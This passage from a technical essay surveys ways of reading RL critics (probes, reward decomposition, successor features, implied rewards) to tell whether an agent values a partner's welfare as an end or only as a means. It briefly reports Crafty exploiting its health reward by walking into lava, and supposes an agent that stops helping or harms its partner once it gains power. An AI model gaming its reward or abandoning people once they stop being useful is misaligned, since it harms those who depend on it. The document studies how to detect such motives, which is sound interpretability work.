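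Attribution can also produce *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a network's output. People infer a lot from these maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) developed a way to check such inferences by changing the game itself, and concluded from three types of map that they are better for exploring than for explaining. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) similarly warn that methods for interpreting trained networks in general often produce measurements with little predictive power.

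### What AlphaZero's critic learned about chess

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network outputs both a choice of moves and a value, which estimates the game's result from the current position. Training compares this value with the final result instead of with the next estimate, but the value still predicts return. Only the result brings reward, and capturing a queen earns none, so any weight the critic gives to a queen reflects her usefulness as a means to a good result.

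McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined this network with *probes*. A probe is a simple model trained to predict a concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, from the activity in one layer of the network. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, and the training method pushed the probes to use only a few of them. McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board and some to predict random numbers. If a probe predicts a concept better from a layer's activity than from the raw board, the network has probably computed something related to that concept.

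They found many human concepts this way. After 64,000 of the million training steps, probes on the tenth and later layers explained more than 75% of the variation in the overall score that Stockfish 8, another chess program, gives a position.

However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the critic's output depends on it. A probe also can't distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it, as McGrath and colleagues point out. Probes could predict threats better from some early layers than from the last ones, which suggests that the network used this information and then dropped it or encoded it differently. A probe could probably find the partner's health in both S's critic and C's, since both need it to predict return.

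To see how concepts relate to the output, McGrath and colleagues used regression. They fitted a formula that predicts the critic's value from a list of named concepts:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is a concept, such as how many more rooks one player has than the other, and each w is its weight. The constant b shifts the total, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. When the only concepts were the differences in piece numbers, the weights had settled by about 128,000 training steps near the conventional values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) got similar figures of 1, 3.05, 3.33, 5.63 and 9.5 from the results of AlphaZero's games, without using its critic.

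McGrath and colleagues then tried broader concepts. Material, roughly the total worth of a player's pieces, began to predict the critic's value at around 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and piece mobility began to predict it at about 32,000. Before he saw these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied sample games between versions of AlphaZero and described a similar order. He found that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material crudely, the one from 32,000 evaluated it well, and the one from 64,000 was better at king safety and would sacrifice material for a long-term attack.

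So a critic can learn early to value something that is only a means, and keep giving it a large weight. A regression weight also doesn't prove that the critic uses the concept at all. If someone regressed the output of S's critic on the green badge and left out health, the badge would get the whole weight of 2.0.

### A critic in a survival game

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, used counterfactual states to study an agent with more varied needs. The agent, which they call Crafty, lives in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures, and has to eat, drink and sleep. Crafty gets a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. It also gains 0.1 for every point of health it recovers and loses 0.1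 for every point it loses. Its health, which can be at most 9, slowly falls when Crafty runs out of food, water or energy, and recovers when Crafty has all three.

Crafty learned with a discount of 0.99 through PPO, a common method for training an actor and a critic together. It trained for 100 billion steps, but Naderi and colleagues studied a copy saved at 10 billion, when its improvement had begun to slow. They took their test states from 10,000 new episodes run with this copy, which had a median length of 632 steps.

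Naderi and colleagues test the critic against what they call an *expected ordering*. They make several altered versions of a state, use the rules of the game to rank them by expected value, and count how often the critic's values follow that ranking. For example, Crafty can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. They took the state just before Crafty's first diamond in each episode and made four versions: one with both the diamond and the pickaxe, one with only the diamond, one with only the pickaxe, and one with neither. The version with both should have the highest value. They left out states in which Crafty had enough materials to make another iron pickaxe. They tested iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, in the same way. For plants, which Crafty can eat only when ripe, they compared a ripe plant with an unripe one.

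| What should raise the value most | States tested | Ordering correct |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond, with an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron, with a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| A ripe plant instead of an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Water in view, when thirsty and in poor health | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| A cow in view, when hungry and in poor health | 9,692 | 83.24% |

A critic with random outputs would put the right version first 25% of the time for diamonds and iron, and 50% of the time for plants. Crafty's critic does far better. But it could pass the diamond test without having learned the rule, because a critic that added one amount for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would also put the version with both first. This seems unlikely for Crafty, because extra items usually lower its critic's output, so a pickaxe would probably lower a state's value unless Crafty had a use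 for it. A more convincing test would check directly whether a diamond adds more value when Crafty has the pickaxe than when it doesn't.

The method also counts an ordering as correct however small the gap between the values, and small gaps can be unreliable. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested a critic on pairs of actions by comparing its values for the resulting states with estimates of how often the agent went on to succeed. The critic ordered 57% of the pairs correctly overall, 53% when the gap was in the smaller half, and 71% when it was in the largest quarter. For Crafty's plants, at least, the average gap was 0.652, which is large compared with the reward of 1 for eating a plant.

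### Could the critic show that water is a means?

The water test is closer to the question about S and C. Let Δ(h, w) be how much the critic's output rises when water is in view, given health h and an internal water level w. Naderi and colleagues took states five steps before Crafty drank, set its health to 2 or 9 and its water level to 0 or 9, then replaced all visible water with grass and measured how much the output fell. They expected Δ(2, 0) to be positive and larger than Δ(2, 9), Δ(9, 0) and Δ(9, 9), since water should help most when Crafty is thirsty and close to death.

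Thirst affected the value of water more consistently than health did. With health at 2, visible water added more value when Crafty was thirsty than when it wasn't in 98.47% of states. When Crafty was thirsty, visible water added more value at health 2 than at health 9 in 85.63% of states. The results for food were similar.

Crafter is a helpful case because its reward function is public. Changes in health bring reward directly, while water and food matter mostly because they affect health. But the first drink and the first cow eaten in each episode also count as achievements and bring a reward of 1 each. Naderi and colleagues used the first suitable drink or meal from each episode, so the critic's value for water may have included the achievement reward in many of their test states.

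Suppose an investigator had only the critic's output and didn't know the reward function. The output would fit an agent for which water is a means to health. But it would fit equally well if a designer had rewarded the agent directly for reaching water, with a larger reward when the agent was thirsty and in poor health. With the right reward amounts, the critic's output would be identical in both cases. The output does show that water is worth more to Crafty when Crafty needs it, but not whether water is an end or a means.

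The output could be even more misleading about health. At full health, Crafty has no health reward left to gain and some to lose. At a health of 2, it could still earn 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 by recovering. Poor health also lowers the value, because Crafty is more likely to die and miss its remaining achievements. When few achievements remain, the critic's output could therefore be higher at poor health than at full health, even though the designer rewards every gain in health. The water test wouldn't reveal this, because each Δ compares two states with the same health.

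Rewarding changes in health also led Crafty to walk into lava, which ended 69.0% of episodes. If Crafty loses a point of health and later regains it, the loss counts for more because it comes first. Once few achievements are left, staying alive can therefore reduce its return, while walking into lava ends the episode without any loss of reward. Crafty had full health just before 57.2% of these deaths, but in almost all cases its food, water or energy was running low. The critic's output was negative just before 71.84% of the deaths. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared. Someone who knew only that Crafty gets reward for health might have expected it to protect its health, but could have learned from the critic's negative outputs that it wouldn't.

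A feature can also affect a critic's output just because it shows how far an episode has gone. Naderi and colleagues took one state from a fifth of the way through each episode and another from four fifths of the way through, then swapped Crafty's inventories, which hold its tools and materials. In 89.1% of the 10,000 pairs, the later inventory lowered the critic's output in both states. Tools don't hurt Crafty, and it needs them for many achievements. But each achievement brings reward only once, and Crafty has no memory, so a full inventory suggests that it has already collected most of the rewards. An investigator who assumed that Crafty wants whatever raises its critic's output would conclude that it prefers not to have tools.

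A critic could come to value a partner's health in the same way. If partners tend to be healthy when food is plentiful, the critic may value a healthy partner as a sign of plenty, even if the partner never brings food and its health isn't in the reward.

### States the critic has never met

If a counterfactual state never came up in training, the critic's output for it is a guess. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how good such guesses are. They rebuilt the Atari game Amidar, in which a player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. They put a trained DQN into states it could have reached but normally didn't, and into others it could never have reached, such as a game that began with an enemy missing or the player in a new place.

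In ordinary play, the network's value estimates had small errors and were too high about as often as too low. In the unfamiliar states, it always overestimated the return, and it also played badly. In one example, Witty and colleagues filled in a single line before the game began, which left the agent with slightly less to do, and its reward fell by a factor of ten.

This is a serious problem when the agent is helpful. The investigator needs the critic's value for an ill partner, but the better an agent looks after its partner, the less its critic is trained on illness. If S learns early on to keep its partner healthy, its critic will rarely be trained on an ill partner after that. Suppose the critic then values an ill partner at 0.5 when the true value is 0. The investigator would conclude that the partner's health is worth 1.5 to S instead of 2.0.

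Some of the Crafter states probably have this problem too. Crafty needs tools to get into caves, so it would rarely be deep in one with the inventory it had near the start.

Changing the network's internal activity instead of the state doesn't avoid the difficulty. McGrath and colleagues warn that such changes can push a network so far from its usual activity that the later layers produce nonsense. They also point out that some features can't change alone. If a queen stands between an attacker and its own king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

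In a simulation, the investigator can check the critic's guess by running the agent from the altered state and comparing the return it gets with the guess. Witty and colleagues measured their network's errors this way. The check needs many runs, and it depends on the agent's behaviour as well as its critic. The designer can also prevent some of the errors by making training more varied. Witty and colleagues found that an agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions did better than the ordinary one in every altered version of the game. For S and C, the designer could start some training runs with an ill partner, so that both critics have some experience of illness before anyone reads them.

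## How can the value of another's welfare be split into an end part and a means part?

Even if S and C both spend some of their training with ill partners, their critics will still assign a healthy partner the same value, 2.0. To tell the agents apart, an investigator has to divide that value into the part that comes from the partner's health itself and the part that comes from what its health leads to. A designer can train a critic to output the two parts separately. If the critic gives only the total, the investigator can try to infer the underlying reward from the critic's output, or can give the critic a state in which the partner is no longer useful to the agent and see how much of the 2.0 remains.

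### A separate output for each kind of reward

In *reward decomposition*, the designer divides the reward into named components and gives the critic a separate output, or *head*, for each one. Each head learns to predict the return from its own component, and the heads add up to the usual value:

Q(s, a) = Q_food(s, a) + Q_health(s, a) + Q_effort(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. With separate heads for food and health, S's critic would value a healthy partner at 2.0 in food and 0 in health. For C's critic, the two values would be swapped.

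Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain single choices by subtracting the heads for one action from the heads for another. The differences show what the agent expects to gain and lose by choosing one action over the other. Suppose each agent can either cure an ill partner, which reduces the agent's own reward by 1, or leave it ill permanently. A cured partner is healthy from the next step on, which is worth 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. The table also includes an agent with mixed motives, whose partner brings food with probability 0.1 and whose reward includes 0.1 for each step at which the partner is healthy.

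| Agent | Effort | Food | Partner's health | Total gain from curing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | −1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Mixed | −1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

An ordinary critic outputs only the last column, which is the same for all three agents. Juozapaitis's group also looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For S that is the food, and for C it is the partner's health. For the mixed agent it is both, because 0.9 alone wouldn't outweigh the disadvantage of 1. In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice's reasons for giving to charity combine in the same way.

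The heads are useful only if they describe what the agent will do. An earlier method, HRA, trains each head as though the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that component alone. If an agent has to choose between gathering food and feeding its partner, the food head predicts the return from always gathering, the health head predicts the return from always feeding, and their sum is more than the agent can ever get. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an HRA agent in a grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs. When it was directly below the treasure, it kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode immediately, and the gold head predicted gold after every other move. Their rule, drQ, finds the action with the highest total and then updates every head as though the agent will take that action. They prove that this gives every head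 the right value in the limit, at least when a table stores a separate number for each state and action.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to actor-critic agents. The simplest version performed much worse than the ordinary algorithm across eight test environments, because learning many predictions at once is harder than learning one. After two changes to the training, it did slightly better than the ordinary algorithm overall.

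They also measure a component's *influence*, roughly how much the agent's preferred action would change if that component were removed from the sum. A component can have a large value but almost no influence if its value is about the same whatever the agent does. If nothing C did could affect its partner's health, C's health head would still give 2.0, but the head's influence would be zero. An investigator could therefore use influence to measure the gap between the reward sense and the decision sense of an end. Influence also varies from state to state. For most of one run by a walking robot, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, but this reversed when the robot was about to fall into a pit. An investigator studying C would therefore examine states in which its partner is in danger.

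The heads can reveal motives that the designer didn't intend. When Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, they were surprised that shaping rewards for slowing down and approaching the landing pad drove almost every choice. The penalty for crashing hardly mattered, even close to the ground. Similarly, an agent that gets a reward for its partner's health and a small bonus for carrying food towards the partner might be feeding the partner for the bonus.

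### The designer has to name the components

Reward decomposition is limited as a way of discovering an agent's ends because it can't find a reward component that nobody listed. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the method, someone divides the reward into meaningful terms before the agent starts learning. Anyone who can do this for S and C can already see that the partner's health is in C's reward and not in S's. The heads are still useful for showing how much of a healthy partner's value comes through each component, and in which states.

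The names of the heads can also mislead. A designer might split S's food reward by source, with one head for food that S gathers and another, labelled "partner", for food that its partner brings. The partner head would then value a healthy partner at 2.0, although S's reward is only for food. Poupart and colleagues warn about arbitrary decompositions and suggest tracing a network's output back through its layers to find the concepts it relies on. Tracing might help with a badly chosen split, but it wouldn't distinguish S's critic from C's, because both rely on the partner's health.

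Researchers have long used this kind of split with several agents. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted their learning rule from earlier work in which each component belonged to a different agent, and *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies reward decomposition to agents that cooperate. The weighted sum in *Be Considerate* would also divide easily into one head for the agent's own reward and one for the other's. None of these works uses the heads to test whether an agent values another's welfare as an end or as a means, so that use is still a proposal.

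### Separating what will happen from what it is worth

A related method can describe part of a finished agent without anyone knowing its reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of features of each step and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The *successor features* are the total amounts of each feature that the agent can expect in future, discounted in the usual way. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the value:

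value = ψ₁w₁ + ψ₂w₂ + …

Each ψ is a successor feature, which describes what will happen, and each w is the weight of that feature in the reward. This division is close to the distinction between means and ends. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that desires food or water more as it grows hungry or thirsty. They model this as a change in the weights, while what leads to food or water stays the same.

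For S and C, let the features be units of food and a 1 for each step at which the partner is healthy. A permanently healthy partner brings S an expected 2.0 units of food, after discounting, and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 healthy steps:

S: 2.0 × 1 + 10 × 0 = 2.0

C: 0 × w_food + 10 × 0.2 = 2.0

C's weight for food makes no difference here because its partner brings none. Now suppose an investigator has only the trained S. They can freeze its behaviour, run the simulation, and measure the 2.0 and the 10 by counting. S's critic supplies the total, but the weights are unknown:

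2.0 × w_food + 10 × w_health = 2.0

This equation fits a weight of 1 for food and 0 for health, but also 0 for food and 0.2 for health, or 0.5 for food and 0.1 for health. Looking at more states doesn't help if food and health always come in the same proportion, because each state gives the same equation. The investigator needs a state in which the partner is healthy but brings no food.

The method also depends on choosing suitable features. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) lists the weighted-sum assumption as a practical limitation, because an arbitrary reward may not fit it. For example, the tall agent in Mao and colleagues' experiment loses reward only while it is ahead of the short agent, and no fixed weights on the two agents' food can reproduce that. Barreto and colleagues point out that the assumption always holds if one of the features is the reward itself. That is enough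 for helping agents move between tasks, which is their purpose, but it would be useless for S and C. The reward would be the only feature that mattered, with a weight of 1, and the weights would not show what the reward depends on.

A formula fitted to the critic's output can't supply the reward's weights, because it also gives weight to means, such as the queen in AlphaZero's chess. In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) fit such a formula in a game where a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger. The formula picks out having the passenger on board, which is a subgoal on the way to delivery.

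Splitting the value by time has a similar problem. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict the outcome of an action separately for each future step. If the outcome is the reward, S and C both get an average of 0.2 at every step, so their predictions match. The predictions would differ only if food and health were predicted separately.

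### Working back from the critic to the reward

The value of a state is the average reward at the next step plus 0.9 times the average value of the state that follows. Rearranging this gives the reward that a critic implies:

implied reward = V(now) − 0.9 × expected V(next)

The investigator doesn't have to list the components of the reward, but does need to know the discount and what tends to happen next. Several methods for learning from demonstrations use this calculation. For example, *IQ-Learn* (2021) learns action values from an expert's behaviour and then calculates the rewards from them. From ten demonstrations by a simulated hopping robot, it recovered rewards whose episode totals had a correlation of 0.99 with the true totals.

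For S and C, the calculation gives the same answer. A healthy partner is worth 2.0 now and will be worth 2.0 at the next step, so the implied reward is

2.0 − 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2

for both agents. Looking at single steps instead of averages doesn't help, because S's partner is still healthy after a step with no delivery, and the critic's output is 2.0 either way.

*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) shows that, for an agent whose behaviour is fixed, each set of action values corresponds to exactly one reward function. This is consistent with the result for S and C, because the reward there depends only on the current state and action, and in that form S and C have the same reward function, which gives 0.2 whenever the partner is healthy. They differ in which event brings the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything calculated from action values inherits their ambiguity,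 so a more sophisticated calculation on the same numbers wouldn't distinguish S from C. A high correlation like IQ-Learn's wouldn't distinguish them either, because S's total reward from its partner would be strongly correlated with C's across long episodes that varied widely in how long the partner was healthy.

Some critics' outputs give even less information. Many training methods use the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average in that state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that advantages don't determine the shaping reward either.

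The calculation can separate S from C if the state shows whether food can arrive. Suppose a gate stands between each agent and its partner. Very occasionally it closes for one step, and the agent can see this. While S's gate is closed, S can't receive food at this step but expects deliveries to resume, so an accurate critic puts the partner's health at 0 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. C still gets its reward, so its critic stays at 2.0. The implied rewards are now

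S: 1.8 − 0.9 × 2.0 = 0

C: 2.0 − 0.9 × 2.0 = 0.2

This requires a critic that responds to the gate. If the gate closes too rarely for S's critic to learn its effect, the critic will still give 2.0, the implied reward will be 0.2, and S will look exactly like C. The critic will also fail to respond to the gate if the agent's observations don't include it. MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar problem in their spacecraft simulation, which waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward. Nothing in the agent's observations changes during the wait, so its prediction of that reward stayed flat when it should have changed as the reward came closer. The prediction became much better once they added a feature showing how long the craft had been still.

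### Small errors can reverse the answer

The implied reward is a small difference between two much larger numbers, which makes it very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the critic's estimate of what health is worth can be wrong by up to 0.15, or 7.5% of 2.0. While S's gate is closed, the estimate might be 0.15 too high now and 0.15 too low for the next step:

1.95 − 0.9 × 1.85 = 0.285

The true answer is 0. If the errors have the opposite signs for C, its implied reward is 1.85 − 0.9 × 2.15 = −0.085, when it should be 0.2. The investigator would conclude that S has a reward for its partner's health and C does not.

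An error of up to e in each estimate can shift the implied reward by up to e + 0.9e = 1.9e. With e = 0.15, that is 0.285, more than the 0.2 that separates the agents. To be sure of placing the two agents on the correct sides of 0.1, the investigator needs e below about 0.05. Errors in the same direction partly cancel. If both estimates are 0.15 too high, the implied reward is off by only 0.15 − 0.135 = 0.015. Errors matter most when they change from one state to the next, as they might when a gate closes.

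A longer planning horizon makes this worse. With Crafty's discount of 0.99, a steady reward of only 0.02 a step makes the partner's health worth 2.0. The implied reward for C would then be 0.02, and the critic's estimates would have to be accurate to about 0.005 to distinguish it reliably from 0. Averaging over many states reduces random errors, but not errors that the critic makes every time the gate closes.

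*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) calculates rewards in the same way, then cuts off extreme values and rescales the rest before training a network on them. This may keep the training stable, but we still can't tell whether a reward of 0.2 came from food or from health.

### Showing the critic a partner that is no use

Closing the gate for one step leaves almost all of the partner's usefulness to S intact, because that usefulness lies in later steps. A more direct test is to show the critic a state in which the partner can never again help or harm the agent, then change the partner from healthy to ill and measure how much the critic's output falls. The fall is the end part of the value, and the means part is whatever else a healthy partner was worth when it could still help or harm the agent. Accurate critics would give the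 following results.

| Situation | Value of health to S | Value of health to C | Implied reward for S | Implied reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries as usual | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Deliveries blocked for one step | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Partner can never help or harm | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the two values differ by 2.0 instead of 0.2, so an error of 0.15 no longer matters much. The mixed agent would keep 1.0, the correct half. This is Kenton and colleagues' test with the critic's output in place of the agent's behaviour, and that substitution is also a proposal.

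The cut has to be permanent, and the state has to show that it is. If S can see that deliveries will resume after ten steps, its partner's health is still worth 0.9¹⁰ × 2.0, or about 0.70, which an investigator might mistake for a modest amount of care. The cut would have to last 29 steps before this value fell below 0.1. As in a behavioural test, the cut also has to cover any warnings or protection. Subtracting the end part from the total gives the means part only if the two parts add together. If an agent were rewarded for its partner's health only when the agent itself was well fed, the food its partner brought would increase the reward for that health, and some of the value would belong to both parts.

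### The same test for an agent that gains power

Suppose S becomes able to reach all the food that its partner brings. The deliveries now add nothing, because S would have collected the same food anyway. The value S places on its partner's welfare therefore changes as it would if the deliveries were blocked forever. The value that remains when the partner is no use should also be what is left to protect the partner once S no longer depends on it.

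A gain in power can also turn a useful partner into a rival. If a healthy partner eats an average of 0.05 units a step that S could now have collected, its health is worth −0.05/(1 − 0.9) = −0.5 to S. S would then give up as much as 0.5 to make its partner ill. If C is also rewarded 1 for each unit of food and faces the same competition, its partner's health is still worth 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 to C. An investigator should remove the rivalry from the test to find out only whether health is an end, but keep it to predict how the agent will treat its partner once the agent is more powerful.

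All of this assumes accurate critics. Suppose S has always depended on its partner. Let h be 1 when the partner is healthy and 0 when it is ill, and let d be 1 when S depends on it and 0 when S doesn't. Either of these formulas fits everything in S's training:

V = 2.0 × h

V = 2.0 × h × d

Since d has always been 1, the two formulas give the same predictions and corrections, so training cannot favour the second, which is the right one. When the investigator shows the critic a state with d = 0, the first formula gives 2.0 and the second gives 0. A network trained only on d = 1 will quite possibly ignore d and keep S's value at 2.0. S would then appear to care about its partner as an end, even though it would learn to stop helping.

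C's critic would also give 2.0, correctly, but perhaps only because it too ignored d. A high value is therefore weak evidence that health is an end if the agent has always been dependent. A value near 0 is somewhat better evidence that health is a means, since a critic that ignored d couldn't produce it, but a network's output can also drop just because the state is unfamiliar.

A critic can learn that something matters only under certain conditions, as Crafty's critic did with diamonds and pickaxes. When Naderi and colleagues tested copies of the critic from earlier in training, its orderings could be noisy if Crafty had never collected the item in question, and they became more accurate as Crafty began to collect it. A critic would probably also need some experience of a useless partner before it could value one correctly.

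### Giving the critic the experience it lacks

The simplest remedy is to include some of these states in training, and they may not have to be common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents on game levels that rarely distinguished the intended goal from a similar one. In one game, when only 1% of the levels distinguished the two goals, agents trained on random levels learned the wrong one. Agents learned the right one when the training method selected levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible score, which made the distinguishing levels more common. But these results are about the agents' behavior, and a critic's estimates could need more experience to become accurate.

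For S, it is easy to work out how much experience a simple critic would need. Suppose the critic stores a single number for the value of a healthy but permanently useless partner, and this starts at 2.0. With a step size of 0.1, each step in that state changes the estimate to

V + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9V − V) = 0.99V

The estimate falls by only 1% with each update, because each correction relies on the same mistaken estimate for the next state. It takes about 69 updates to halve it and about 300 to bring it below 0.1, which is about 30,000 training steps if 1% of them involve a useless partner. C's estimate stays at 2.0.

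This remedy hurts the partner, because S learns not to help when it has nothing to gain. The designer can avoid this by freezing the actor and training only a copy of the critic, so S's behaviour doesn't change.

Another remedy is to learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and use it to work out the value of health after the cut. The critic may already contain some of this information. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) introduce P-learning, which finds a world model consistent with an agent's action values, behaviour and rewards. In one experiment, they trained an agent to move a simulated arm to chosen positions and extracted its world model. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching chosen speeds, which the original agent had never trained for.

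However, P-learning requires the rewards to find the world model, while the implied-reward calculation requires what happens next to find the reward. An investigator with only the critic's 2.0 has neither, so they can't tell whether the partner brings food or its health is rewarded directly. The agent must also have trained on enough different goals. Letcher and colleagues prove that one goal is generally enough in a finite world without randomness, but their guarantee for a finite world with randomness requires at least as many goals as there are states. They often needed fewer in practice, though the most random version of their four-room maze still took 20. S has only one reward, and its deliveries are random.

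Even a good world model might fail on this question. If it has learned that a healthy partner leads to food 20% of the time, but not how the food gets to S, it could keep predicting deliveries when the gate is closed. Letcher and colleagues tested their models on new goals in the same world, but blocking the deliveries changes the world. In a simulation, the designer can avoid this error by using the simulator's own rules instead. They still need the reward to turn a prediction about food and health into a value.

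The most reliable remedy is to make the partner useless and let the whole agent continue training with its original reward. MacGlashan and colleagues explain that adjusting a finished critic isn't enough, because its heads predict what will happen under the agent's current behaviour. Setting one component's weight to 0 therefore doesn't show how the agent would behave after learning without it. Retraining does show this, but it takes time and leaves the designer with a changed agent. It is also the test someone would run to see whether the agent's care persists, so it is unclear whether the critic adds anything.

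Reading the value estimates can at least give an earlier answer than watching behaviour. After ten updates without deliveries, S's estimate has fallen from 2.0 to about 1.81, while C's is still 2.0. If S acts on this estimate, it will keep giving up 1 unit of reward to cure an ill partner until the estimate falls below 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which takes 59 updates. Until then, an investigator who watched only behaviour would see no difference between S and C. In a real network, though, the early fall would be visible only if it were larger than the critic's ordinary fluctuations.

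## Does an agent that represents another's needs also value them?

A critic outputs one number, but its network holds much more information, including some about the partner's health. An investigator who finds this information in S could easily mistake it for concern for the partner.

An investigator might find that the partner's health is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the network's activity. The partner's health may also affect the agent's choices, which the investigator can check by altering the activity that carries it and seeing whether the agent acts differently. The agent may even treat the partner's health as an end when it chooses, but the investigator can check this only with a partner that is no use to the agent, and only this check would separate S from C.

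### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how far the information that can be decoded from a language model's activity differs from the information the model uses. They instructed the model to give false answers about whether statements were true, and used an existing probe to read truth from its activity. They split this activity into 16,384 features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activity as a combination of simpler features. They then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

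Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists switched the model's answer for 13% of the statements, and removing 54 switched it for 27%. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe switched 6%, and removing random ones switched 1%. The gap was smaller on statements not used in the rankings, at 12.2% against 8.5%. So the probe relied partly on features the model used, but the probe's weights alone didn't show which ones.

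Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activity for the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from that activity. An investigator who can't decode a partner's hunger therefore can't assume that the agent ignores it. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activity for the objects, but replacing that activity no longer changed the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing.

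### Agents that learn what their partners can do

Agents can learn a lot about a partner without any component designed to model it. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a joint reward for each soup they deliver. The two jobs are putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Partners differed in how fast they did each job, and the agent could learn a partner's speeds only from experience. The agent had a memory and could choose which job its partner worked on.

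They compared this agent with three others: one with no memory, one trained with a single partner, and one trained with many partners whose jobs it couldn't choose. The main agent delivered more soup than the agent without memory and the agent trained with a single partner, even when its partners had combinations of speeds it hadn't encountered in training. It also tended to give each partner more of the job that partner did faster.

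Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained probes to predict the partners' speeds from each agent's memory, using 46 partners in each of five kitchens. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, which makes sense because the agent hadn't yet seen its partner work. Their accuracy rose during the episode, most of all for the agent that had trained with many partners and could choose their jobs. Accuracy was lowest for the agent that couldn't choose, even though its partners switched jobs halfway through so it could see them do both. The probes did better even on the agent that had trained with only one partner.

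When a partner that was faster at serving replaced one that was faster with ingredients, an agent with the main design that had been trained with such changes moved the new partner to serving, and soup production recovered. In a separate experiment, agents that could see only their own square still learned to work with partners of different abilities. They delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

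This is good evidence that the agents modelled their partners, but it isn't evidence that they cared about them. The agents are rewarded for soups, and a partner in this kitchen can't go hungry or fall ill. An agent tracks its partner's speed much as a cook tracks which burner heats up faster. The agent that couldn't act on the information retained the least of it, which suggests that an agent represents what is useful to know about its partner. S might therefore represent its partner's health in great detail because S depends on the partner for food.

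Mon-Williams and colleagues chose their agent's speed partly because a faster agent had less reason to model its partner and learned a way of working that didn't depend on the partner's abilities. They give no measurements of this effect. If S became able to gather all its own food and continued to learn, its record of its partner's health might fade in the same way.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about how the agent uses its memory. The agent gives faster partners more suitable work, so it must use some information about speed, but nobody tested whether changing the activity that the probes read would change the agent's choices. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting an agent with its memory from an earlier episode with the same partner. An investigator could instead use its memory from an episode with a different partner. If the agent then assigned the wrong job, this would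 show that its memory affects its choice.

### Seeing a need and being disturbed by it

A test for care needs a partner with something at stake. Yoshida and Man used a Partner that relies on a Possessor for food, and they separately varied whether the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy and whether that energy affected the Possessor's own drive.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Partner's energy affects its drive | Learns to share food |
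|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no |
| Cognitive | yes | no | no |
| Affective | no | yes | yes |
| Full | yes | yes | yes |

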